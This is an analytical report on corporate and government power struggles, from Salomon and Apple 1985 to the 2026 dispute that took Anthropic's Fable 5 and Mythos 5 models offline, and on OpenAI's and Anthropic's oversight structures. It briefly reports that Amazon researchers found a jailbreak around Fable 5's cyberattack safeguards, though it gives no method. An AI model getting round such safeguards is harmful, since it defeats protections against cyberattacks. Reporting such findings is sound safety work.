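McDonough told Congress that nobody at the Fed had pressured anyone and that the rescue used "not one penny of public money". He was defending his own decision, and his examiners supervised some of the banks in the room, so those banks may have found his invitation hard to decline. But two firms did refuse, which supports his claim that nobody was pressured. The terms were also hard on the fund's owners, though bankruptcy might have left them with nothing.

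The stronger objection is that the firms the Fed called first helped write the terms for everyone else and saw what the fund owned. That information was valuable to any trader who knew the fund might soon have to sell. Goldman Sachs was also helping to plan the joint rescue while bidding against it. McDonough did pause the talks so that the fund could consider the rival offer, but a public process would have had rules for such a conflict of interest.

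Salomon's treatment is open to a similar complaint. The Treasury Secretary would hardly have kept calling back all Sunday for a small bond dealer caught using customers' names. But a small dealer's bankruptcy would not have worried him either, and the biggest firms usually have the best contacts, so it is hard to tell whether Salomon got its second hearing because of its size or its contacts.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

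Anthropic's first major dispute with the government, earlier in 2026, concerned a military contract. The Department of Defense wanted to use the company's AI models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the two sides could not agree, the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. Military contractors could no longer use the models in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

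*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes those steps, all of them formal. Its short account of the dispute does not cover private appeals, so it cannot show whether anyone made them or whether they would have helped. Relations later improved. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles to bring the company back into contact with the administration.

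### How one call helped take two models offline

Reporters have uncovered much more about June's private contacts. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also told Bessent about it.

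The accounts differ on why Jassy spoke to Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon say that Jassy mentioned the problem during a scheduled White House call about something else, and that officials there urged him to speak to Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico story (Cai and Haslett, 2026), cites a person who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. If that is right, the government was using its contacts to gather information, and Jassy was hardly lobbying. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also told Bessent that he was worried about every leading company's models. It is unclear whether he expected the government to act against Anthropic alone.

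Jassy's call was only one of the causes. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the administration also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was reportedly pushing for them before Fable came out. Officials took Jassy's warning seriously partly because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, which gave them little reason to think he was exaggerating.

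Officials spent much of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to withdraw the model voluntarily. Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision (Fortune 2026, citing Politico). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

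Amodei called Lutnick that night and pointed out that the order would force the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios. Few chief executives can reach a cabinet member by phone within hours, but the call gained Amodei nothing. He spent the weekend calling officials, again without success.

Buffett had fared much better with Brady in a single afternoon. He accepted that Salomon had done wrong, but argued that the punishment would hurt people the Treasury wanted to protect, and he brought new management. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the offence was trivial because the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. Cybersecurity experts later made a similar point in an open letter, so the company may well have been right. But officials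 would have had to admit a mistake to accept its argument, while Buffett's let them soften the penalty and still look tough. Withdrawing a three-day-old model also did not threaten a financial crash.

Officials complained about Anthropic's manner as well. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that colleagues who had wanted to give the company another chance now felt betrayed. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release and that it had never refused to fix the problem. The unnamed officials had an interest in blaming Anthropic, but their remarks suggest that the earlier thaw had depended on a few people's goodwill and that the company had used up much of it.

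### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Tom Brown, a co-founder, spoke several times that weekend with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and could go through the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists. The talks still reached an impasse on Tuesday.

Anthropic offered changes, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, said they were not good enough. Anthropic then improved its filter for dangerous requests and later reported that, in more than 99% of cases, the new version blocked the technique Amazon had found. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5. In a letter that day, Lutnick noted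 "significant progress" and a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on standards for future releases. The agency heads gradually approved the changes, and Fable 5 came back on July 1.

Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) credits Bessent and Lutnick with helping calm the dispute. Both had helped start it, so Anthropic was dealing with the people who had imposed the restrictions, not with allies who could overrule them. Even with their help, the company needed the Pentagon and the NSA to agree. Brown's conversations probably sped up the work by showing officials what Anthropic could change, but the models stayed offline until the company had made the changes.

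The role of investors and rivals in the models' return is unclear. Amazon stepped back from the negotiations after raising the alarm. Axios's account of the return names officials and Anthropic staff but does not mention investors lobbying for it. Sam Altman sat beside President Trump at a G7 summit session during the dispute but did not comment on it publicly. A source told Axios that OpenAI could not see into Anthropic's talks, and nothing in these reports shows that Altman influenced them.

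### What personal access can and cannot obtain

A well-connected person can get a hearing from a government within hours, which Salomon badly needed. They can also supply facts that officials lack, as Buffett did about Salomon's debts and Jassy did about Fable, but they cannot control what officials do with those facts. Jassy's call contributed to an order that took Fable off the market, even though his own company had invested in Anthropic. Anthropic might have been better off if its investor had had no contacts in Washington.

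Personal contacts are much less able to make a government abandon its aim. The Treasury kept its ban on Salomon's bids for customers. Commerce lifted its restrictions after 19 days, once it had obtained the changes it wanted, which was closer to a settlement than a defeat. OpenAI's directors had to decide within days, before their employees left. Lutnick could wait, while Anthropic was losing customers with each day offline and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Emerson's terms, Anthropic depended on the government's permission far more than the government depended on Fable. Salomon had a better bargaining position because the Treasury needed orderly markets and could not easily punish the firm without endangering them.

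A company that wants to escape a government's decision has to find a reason that government officials can accept as their own. It also has to persuade several agencies, since one sympathetic secretary may not be enough. A court could overrule them all, and the legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But lawsuits take time, and Anthropic complied.

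Others also cannot easily rely on what a company obtains from officials by telephone. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was on hold while Anthropic negotiated, and OpenAI had to conduct its own daily talks with officials. Written commitments, such as those OpenAI gave two state attorneys general in 2025, at least record what the two sides have agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a fixed procedure for reviewing new models, but Congress has not passed any of the proposed AI laws that might create one.

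## Cases in which the formal body prevailed, and what differed

The Commerce Department could outwait Anthropic, and some company boards have outwaited a famous founder or chief executive. Fewer people write about those cases than about the ones in which the board reversed its decision. Suppose 100 boards dismiss powerful executives and 90 of the dismissals hold. If journalists write at length about eight of the ten reversals but only nine of the 90 dismissals that held, a reader of those 17 accounts will conclude that boards lose nearly half the time.

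Boards that never dare to act leave little evidence. If OpenAI's board had not shrunk in 2023, outsiders might never have heard of Sutskever's doubts about Altman. Nobody can recover most of those cases, but researchers can study fights that the board or the owner won and ask what was different about them.

### Apple, 1985

Steve Jobs co-founded Apple, chaired its board and ran the division that made the Macintosh. In 1983 he recruited John Sculley from PepsiCo as chief executive. Jobs reported to Sculley as a division head, but Sculley reported to the board that Jobs chaired. In *Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs*, Uttal (1985) reconstructed their 1985 break from the accounts of participants who spoke anonymously.

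Jobs's division had planned to sell 150,000 Macintoshes over Christmas 1984 but fell about 50,000 short, and important parts of the system were months late. On April 11, 1985, the board resolved that Jobs would give up the division. Uttal's sources said the directors had been pushing a reluctant Sculley to assert himself since December. In Mac History's *Showdown at Apple*, Sculley tells the directors to back him or look for a new chief executive. Both accounts could be true, since directors who wanted him to be firmer may have welcomed an ultimatum.

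The board set no date for the change, and Jobs stayed in his post for another six weeks. He and Sculley had agreed that Jean-Louis Gassée, the head of Apple France, would eventually take over. When Gassée demanded a written date, Jobs began telling friends that the board would have to choose between Sculley and him. On May 23, he told his top aides that Sculley wanted him out, and they proposed calling the directors one by one to win them over.

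Sculley heard of the plan almost at once. Walter Isaacson's biography *Steve Jobs* (2011) names Gassée, who was about to replace Jobs and in whom Jobs had confided, as the person who told him. At nine the next morning Sculley confronted Jobs in front of the senior executives, who spent three hours trying and failing to find a role for Jobs. According to Uttal, two of the most important executives, Delbert Yocam and William Campbell, felt unable to speak up for either man. In Isaacson's later account, the executives backed Sculley one after another.

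The directors had already decided to support Sculley, and one had told Jobs so and urged him to stop being childish. Jobs invited another director, Mike Markkula, to dinner with his aides that weekend, but Markkula said little except that a reorganisation was coming. Jobs owned 11.3% of the stock and Markkula 9%, so even together they could not have replaced the board. Markkula and Arthur Rock, the venture capitalist who was pressing Sculley to act, had both backed Apple since the 1970s. Jobs had an elite network, but its members had staked their money and reputations on the company as well as on him.

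Jobs also had weaker support in his own division than it seemed. His aides had promised to stick with him, but without much enthusiasm. According to Low End Mac, his marketing chief, Mike Murray, had written a memo that spring saying that Jobs's ideas came "at the clear expense of corporate survival". Murray still begged him not to resign.

On May 31 Apple announced a reorganization that left Jobs with no operating role. Yocam took over engineering and manufacturing, Gassée product development, and Campbell American sales. Two weeks later the company said it would close three of its six factories and cut 1,200 jobs, a fifth of its staff. Its shares fell to a three-year low of $14.25. But Apple had about $190 million in cash and no long-term debt, so no lender or investor had to approve what the board had done.

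Jobs's engineering chief, Robert Belleville, quit in May. Jobs remained chairman until September, when he told the directors that he was starting a company and would take no key employees. The next day he named five managers who were joining him: Susan Barnes, George Crow, Dan'l Lewin, Rich Page and Bud Tribble. The directors felt double-crossed and talked of suing, according to Tech Insider's *Apple Board Fuming at Steve Jobs*. Jobs resigned, and Apple sued but soon settled. Apple still had about 4,800 employees, and no one was offering to hire them all during an industry slump.

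The decision held for more than a decade. Apple bought Jobs's new company, NeXT, around the end of 1996, and within months Fortune (1997) saw his influence throughout Apple's reorganisation plan, although he had no operating role or board seat. His best friend Larry Ellison, the chief executive of the software company Oracle, told the magazine he could raise the money for Jobs to take over Apple "in a week". Jobs was running the company by that autumn. His fame and friends gave him more influence in 1997 partly because Apple was by then losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

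### Hewlett-Packard, 2010

In 2010 Ellison defended another friend, Mark Hurd, who had run Hewlett-Packard (HP), then the world's largest technology company, since 2005. A former contractor had accused Hurd of sexual harassment, and outside lawyers and HP's general counsel investigated. The board concluded that he had not broken the harassment policy, but it objected to expense reports that allegedly concealed a relationship with the contractor. Hurd resigned under pressure on August 6.

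HP had prepared the announcement well. Its press release, reproduced in World of Print's *HP CEO Mark Hurd Resigns; CFO Cathie Lesjak Appointed Interim CEO* (2010), named Lesjak, the finance chief and a 24-year HP employee, as interim chief executive and raised the company's forecast for the year. A stock analyst told the Associated Press (2010) that the affair came down to "one person doing some really stupid things", so investors could see that the business was sound. The weak point was that Lesjak had ruled herself out as the permanent chief executive.

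Investors sold HP's shares anyway. The price fell from a close of $46.30 just before the news to $42.62 by Monday, in trading nearly nine times heavier than usual, according to CBS News' *Investors Dump HP Shares After CEO Shakeup*. On August 20 it was $39.77, and a later Associated Press report (2010) put the total loss since Hurd's resignation at about $15 billion. Some of the later fall probably had other causes, because analysts were also worried about weak demand for personal computers.

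Ellison attacked the board that first Monday in an email to the *New York Times*. He called its decision the worst "since the idiots on the Apple board fired Steve Jobs" (Reuters, carried by the Deccan Herald) and claimed that the directors had split six to four over publishing the harassment claim. HP replied that the directors had voted unanimously for Hurd's resignation (Associated Press, 2010). Ellison and HP could both have been right, because they were describing different votes. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and HP director, answered in a statement that HP "is not about any one person" (eWeek, *HP's Hurd Resignation Brought Questions About Scandal, Company Future*).

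Oracle was one of HP's business partners, but Ellison had no vote at HP and controlled no money that it urgently needed. In September he hired Hurd as a president of Oracle. HP sued, arguing that Hurd could not do the job without using HP's secrets, and settled within two weeks after Hurd gave up some of his HP stock. Nadella offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, whereas Ellison hired only Hurd. If anything, this helped HP's board, because Hurd was no longer available to come back.

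The board then chose badly, appointing Léo Apotheker, a former head of the German software company SAP, and dismissing him after 11 months. *Ex-Board Member Says HP Is Committing 'Corporate Suicide'*, theodp's summary of a *New York Times* column, reports that HP's shares lost 49% in the year after Hurd left. The column blamed Apotheker's abrupt change of strategy. In an interview reported in Jeff Burt's *HP's Problems Fall on Hurd, Fiorina, Board Chairman Says* (2011), HP's chairman, Ray Lane, instead blamed deep budget cuts under Hurd and his predecessor, Carly Fiorina, for holding back innovation. Lane had arrived with Apotheker and had good reason to defend him, but cuts to research can take years to affect sales.

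The 49% therefore overstates the damage from dismissing Hurd, since a better successor might have avoided much of it. The board was ill-equipped to find one. Fortune's *How Hewlett-Packard lost its way* (2012) describes directors who accused one another of lying and leaking and tended to pick whoever seemed least like the last chief executive.

Within six months of Hurd's exit, the chairs of three board committees had also left (Fortune, 2011), and the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating his departure. The board's decision still stood, and no public evidence suggests that Ellison or Hurd forced the chairs out. Their replacements joined after Apotheker did, so they count as co-opted directors under Coles and colleagues' measure. Lane said that the board's first priority was "to support Leo".

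### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in 2010. They sold it to Google in January 2014 for about $600 million, which gave Google all the votes. Accounts differ on how much the founders needed the money. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis puts more weight on long-term funding. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby argues that Hassabis knew the AI race would depend on who could afford to keep going, and the sale gave him an owner with almost unlimited cash.

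Before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind might build. One of Hodson's sources said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said all three founders sat on the board. In this report's terms, the agreement was contractual leverage. It may have been strong, but it applied to a technology that did not yet exist. The companies never named the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it was doing anything.

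The founders relied on informal influence for everything else. Many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and might have followed him to a competitor. DeepMind's victories at the board game Go and elsewhere brought Google good publicity. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and head of its parent company, Alphabet, was sympathetic, but he stepped down in December 2019.

Google's takeover of DeepMind's health division in 2018 showed the limits of this influence. Suleyman had written two years earlier that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice of the change, but told Hodson that no contract would move to Google without the hospitals' consent, so Suleyman's promise may have held in a narrow sense. The division had an outside review panel, but one member, Mike Bracken,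 had quit in 2017 because he thought it was mostly for show. Its chairman, Julian Huppert, replied that members could speak publicly, which company directors cannot do in the same way.

Hassabis had sought more independence from Google since 2015, when he asked for DeepMind to become a separate company within Alphabet. Alphabet's executives refused because AI was too important and DeepMind's only customer was Google. In 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes Parmy Olson's May 2021 report in the *Wall Street Journal* that Google had ended the talks. The founders had suggested a nonprofit legal structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had invested. A council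 of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

DeepMind said at the time that it had only "explored different structures" and still had operational autonomy. It had lost £477 million in 2019. To separate DeepMind from Google, the founders would have needed Google's consent and someone else to cover losses on that scale every year. They could have threatened to leave with their researchers, who would have lost access to Google's computers, but no public evidence shows that they made this threat.

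Google's promises still had some value. In 2019 Hodson found that Google had not interfered much with DeepMind, and over the five years to 2024 Google put more than $9.6 billion into DeepMind's running costs. The researchers had a freedom that few companies would have paid for, but only for as long as it suited Google. In 2023, after ChatGPT threatened its search business, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The merger made DeepMind much less separate from the rest of Google, but Hassabis gained influence inside the company because he ran the combined group.

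Google's public pledges were no better protected. In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract, it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that London staff then sought union recognition and asked Google to restore the pledge and set up an independent ethics body. DeepMind's founders had negotiated for an ethics board twelve years earlier.

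In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google did not appoint another chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's technology chief, took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers told Nolan (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) that DeepMind was losing its independence, while Google said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a report that Hassabis had chosen to step back about a year earlier, so he was probably not forced out.

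Several well-known researchers have left DeepMind for Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff can clearly find work elsewhere. But they have mostly left a few at a time, for their own reasons, and Google has lost talent without facing a demand it had to answer.

### The corporate cases compared

The table covers the contested corporate decisions described so far. At Uber and WeWork, the founders held the formal power, so the decision under pressure was each founder's decision to stay. "Largest holder" means the shareholder with the most votes.

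| Case | Ready successor | Need for outside money | Staff exit option | Published reasons | Support of the largest holder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 1985 | Yes | No | Weak | Hardly any | No (Jobs, 11.3%) | Held |
| Hewlett-Packard, 2010 | Interim only | No | Weak | Yes | No dominant holder | Held, but several directors soon left |
| DeepMind, 2015–21 | Not needed | Google no, DeepMind yes | Good, but never used jointly | Few | Yes (Google, sole owner) | Google's refusal held |
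| Allegro, 2012 | Yes | Investors could demand cash back | No known offer | Unclear | No (Klaassen) | Held, but one director lost his seat |
| Market Basket, 2025 | Yes | No | Weak | Yes, later in court | Yes (the sisters together) | Held |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Yes, two outsiders | Only after the walkout | No other employer, but staff walked out | Unclear | Yes, until they sold | Reversed |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No | Yes | Very strong | One vague accusation | No voting shareholders | Reversed |
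| Theranos, 2008 | Interim only | Yes | Not tested | No | Unclear | Reversed within hours |
| Uber, 2017 | No | Not urgent | No known part | Letter stayed private | Yes (Kalanick) | Founder gave way |
| WeWork, 2019 | Yes | Desperate | No known part | Prospectus was public | Yes (Neumann) | Founder gave way |

In seven of these cases, a board tried to remove a founder or chief executive from day-to-day control. The boards of Apple, Hewlett-Packard, Allegro and Market Basket (2025) succeeded, while those of OpenAI, Theranos and Market Basket (2014) failed.

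All four successful boards had someone who could run the company immediately, even if Lesjak would do so only temporarily. None of them urgently needed new money from people who opposed the decision. At Allegro, the investors who could ask for cash supported the board. No outside company had offered jobs to the whole staff. OpenAI's board had none of these advantages. A ready successor is not enough, since Market Basket had two in 2014 and the employees refused to work for them.

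Shareholder support predicts the outcome less reliably than the law would suggest. Apple and Allegro each prevailed against their largest individual shareholder. The owners who fired Arthur Demoulas in 2014 held a majority but ended up selling to him. Kalanick and Neumann also had the votes, but both stepped down. Ownership did decide the outcome at DeepMind, where the owner also funded the company.

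How fully a board explained its decision in public is not closely related to whether it prevailed either. Apple's directors explained very little and still prevailed. They had cash and a working management team, so they did not depend on an outsider's patience. OpenAI's directors depended on Nadella's patience, so their silence hurt them more.

The cases suggest that a dismissal is likely to hold if the company can operate the following week without the person dismissed. As with Emerson's idea of dependence, someone has to judge this before the vote, based on the company's cash, the named successor and what the senior managers say they will do. Apple's board could have passed that test in May 1985, but OpenAI's could not have in November 2023.

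Seven cases cannot establish such a rule. A condition that has nothing to do with the outcome but is present in four of the seven cases has a 1 in 35 chance of matching the four successes exactly. With five unrelated conditions of this kind, the chance that at least one matches exactly is about 13%. Some of the entries are also open to argument. Market Basket needed no outside money when its board acted in 2014 but badly needed cash two months later, and the money column fits the rule much better if one uses the second date.

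The conditions also tend to occur together. A company with plenty of cash can more easily keep its managers and attract a successor, so these cases cannot show which advantage helped the boards win. The cases are also all famous, including those the boards won. People remember Apple's decision because Jobs came back, and Hewlett-Packard's because the next chief executive failed. A better test would start with every founder dismissed from a company above a certain size over, say, 20 years, and record the state of each company on the day of the vote before looking up who won.

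## How OpenAI and Anthropic are governed now, tested against the same pressures

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Anthropic changed its charter for its initial public offering in November 2026. In each company, a body with a duty to the mission now has the right to choose most or all of the directors. Legal rights did not save OpenAI's directors in 2023, so four other questions matter as much: whether such a body would know enough to act, whether it could withstand a loss of money or computing power, whether it could survive a staff revolt, and who would choose its new members.

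### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The nonprofit that began OpenAI is now the OpenAI Foundation. It owns 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, but it can appoint and remove every director. It keeps that authority under a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, who oversees the state's charities (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

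The memorandum also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt the release of a model. It can do so even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so it does not have to show that anyone broke a rule. Halting a release is a much smaller step than sacking a chief executive. Staff and investors are less likely to revolt because the chief executive stays in place.

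An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated alternative ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to overrule that decision, perhaps after the company has planned the launch and promised the model to customers. Stopping a release probably gets harder as the launch date approaches, so the committee's power is most useful when it learns about a model early.

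Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The overlap also weakens the foundation's right to remove company directors. Suppose the foundation had nine directors and seven sat on both boards. Removing a company director would take five votes, so the two who sat only on the foundation's board would need the support of three colleagues who also sat on the company's board.

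Two appointments reduce this problem a little. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear the discussions without sharing the directors' responsibility for the company's profits.

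Aprill thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants, with little control over the business. That seems right, because the foundation kept the most important power in company law. But she also pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell how well such a company is run, because the law requires it to disclose little.

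### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic separates ownership from control more elaborately, with five classes of stock. The table follows Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, and Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), an article that was co-written with a bot and draws on November's final prospectus.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
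|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

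The general vote decides most shareholder questions and elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders can therefore pick those three, whatever the public investors want. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) names the seven founders as Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is the president and chairs the board; Christopher Olah; Sam McCandlish; Jared Kaplan; Jack Clark; and Tom Brown. Any four of them can decide how to vote the founders' share, so the Amodeis need the support of only two others.

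If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If only three remained, two of them could presumably control most of the general vote.

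The founders hold about 57% of the vote in practice, rather than 50.1%, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The founders' combined 1.7 billion Class A shares are about 10% of that total. About a third of all shares are Class N, which have no vote, so the founders hold about 15% of the Class A shares. This adds about 7 points to their 50.1%.

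The trust, a newer kind of institution, is meant to help directors balance profit against the public benefit at "key junctures", when the company's decisions could affect people far outside it, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. When Morley and colleagues described the original design in 2023, the trust chose one of five directors and was due to choose three of five later. Since February 2026, it has had the right to choose four of seven.

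Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and must tell the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

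### What the trust can do

The trust's main power is over directors, but it is also entitled to advance notice of some company plans. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum writer loops (2026), examined the charter in force in early October. That charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and before most of its shares changed hands. The trustees could then ask their directors to oppose the step, or replace directors who refused.

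Accounts of the trust's power over other decisions differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's October filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the trust can block only a few structural changes and must otherwise work through the directors it elects.

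The trustees cannot directly stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. They would have to persuade the board to stop it, or replace enough directors to change the board's decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board. OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer and more direct right to stop a release.

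The trust's majority of four seats out of seven may also be less secure than it looks. Zinner notes that one of the four seats requires additional approval. If the founders or the rest of the board hold that power of approval, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors, and determined founders could deny them a majority by refusing every candidate for the fourth seat.

### Who could remove the trust

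*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier forum post, argued that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company's charter contained no such override when loops examined it in early October. It allowed the trust's special share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. Any way of removing the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

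The *Financial Times* has reported that removing the trust takes 85% of the votes. If that means 85% of the general vote under the new share structure, the founders hold a veto, because everyone else together has at most 49.9%. But the founders could not remove the trust alone. With only their special share, they would be 34.9 points short, which is about 70% of all the Class A votes. If they also voted their own Class A shares, they would still need about 28 points, or roughly two-thirds of the votes held by other people. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares would not count toward the vote.

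But the 85% threshold may belong to the rules from before the flotation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the October filing, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree, which would be an easier route. That would explain why Anthropic created the Class E shares, which, according to Popular AI, give employees a vote on specified protections. Under that rule, the founders would not need to win over any public investors, let alone two-thirds of them.

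The employees' vote protects the trust in an ordinary year, because founders who grew tired of the trustees could not remove them without persuading thousands of people, many of whom presumably joined Anthropic because of its mission. In a crisis, the vote could make the trustees easier to remove. Executives and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when 97% of employees signed the letter threatening to leave. The same level of support at Anthropic would pass almost any voting threshold, so a similar alliance there might remove the trustees by vote, without needing such a threat.

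Anthropic has changed its structure several times when none of the groups that must agree objected. Stokel-Walker calls the structure very hard to change because it needs agreement from several groups, and that is true when one of them objects. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special share before the IPO, and the share is now in the charter. The investors who gave up their say presumably expected to profit from the IPO.

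### Whether the overseers would know enough

OpenAI's old directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and, by Toner's account, heard something untrue about GPT-4's safety approvals. The new committee has more technical expertise. Kolter and Christiano can read a safety evaluation themselves and notice what is missing, which was harder for Toner and McCauley and impossible for Theranos's directors.

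The committee's members still depend on the company to tell them what it is about to release and what its tests found. The Safety Advisory Group works for OpenAI, and its recommendations go to Altman, whom the committee would have to overrule. The committee's best protection is its right to stop a model that has met every threshold. It can refuse a release until the company supplies the evidence, as the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model can when some projects might do her real harm. This would delay every launch that lacked good evidence, and the members would face complaints from the whole company each time.

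Anthropic's trustees have less direct access to information. They do not sit on the board, and the company must notify them only of certain events. If the directors learned of half of all serious problems and told the trustees about 60% of those, the trustees would hear of only 30%. The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how a regulated industry tests risky products, but neither he nor Liddell has a background in AI research.

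None of the four trustees is an AI safety specialist, although Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees should have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Stubbs should be able to follow a technical argument, and Fontaine has contacts who understand military uses of AI. The trustees can also hire experts, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong, and a specialist is more likely to. OpenAI's arrangement is better on this point, at least on paper.

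### Money and computing power

Investors can't unseat the members of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust as easily as they can unseat an ordinary board. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have no vote on either body. But Microsoft also had no vote in 2023, and in June 2026 Amazon's warning to the Treasury Secretary helped take two of Anthropic's models offline, although Amazon's stock gave it no right to make that decision.

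OpenAI now has several lenders and suppliers, so no single company could deprive it of essential resources the way Microsoft might have in 2023. The pressure now comes partly from the foundation's own finances. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the foundation's 26% stake would lose $26 billion. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but the foundation would have less to spend on its charitable work, and a conscientious director could count that as harm to the mission. This gives the foundation a reason to hesitate that the old board did not have in this form.

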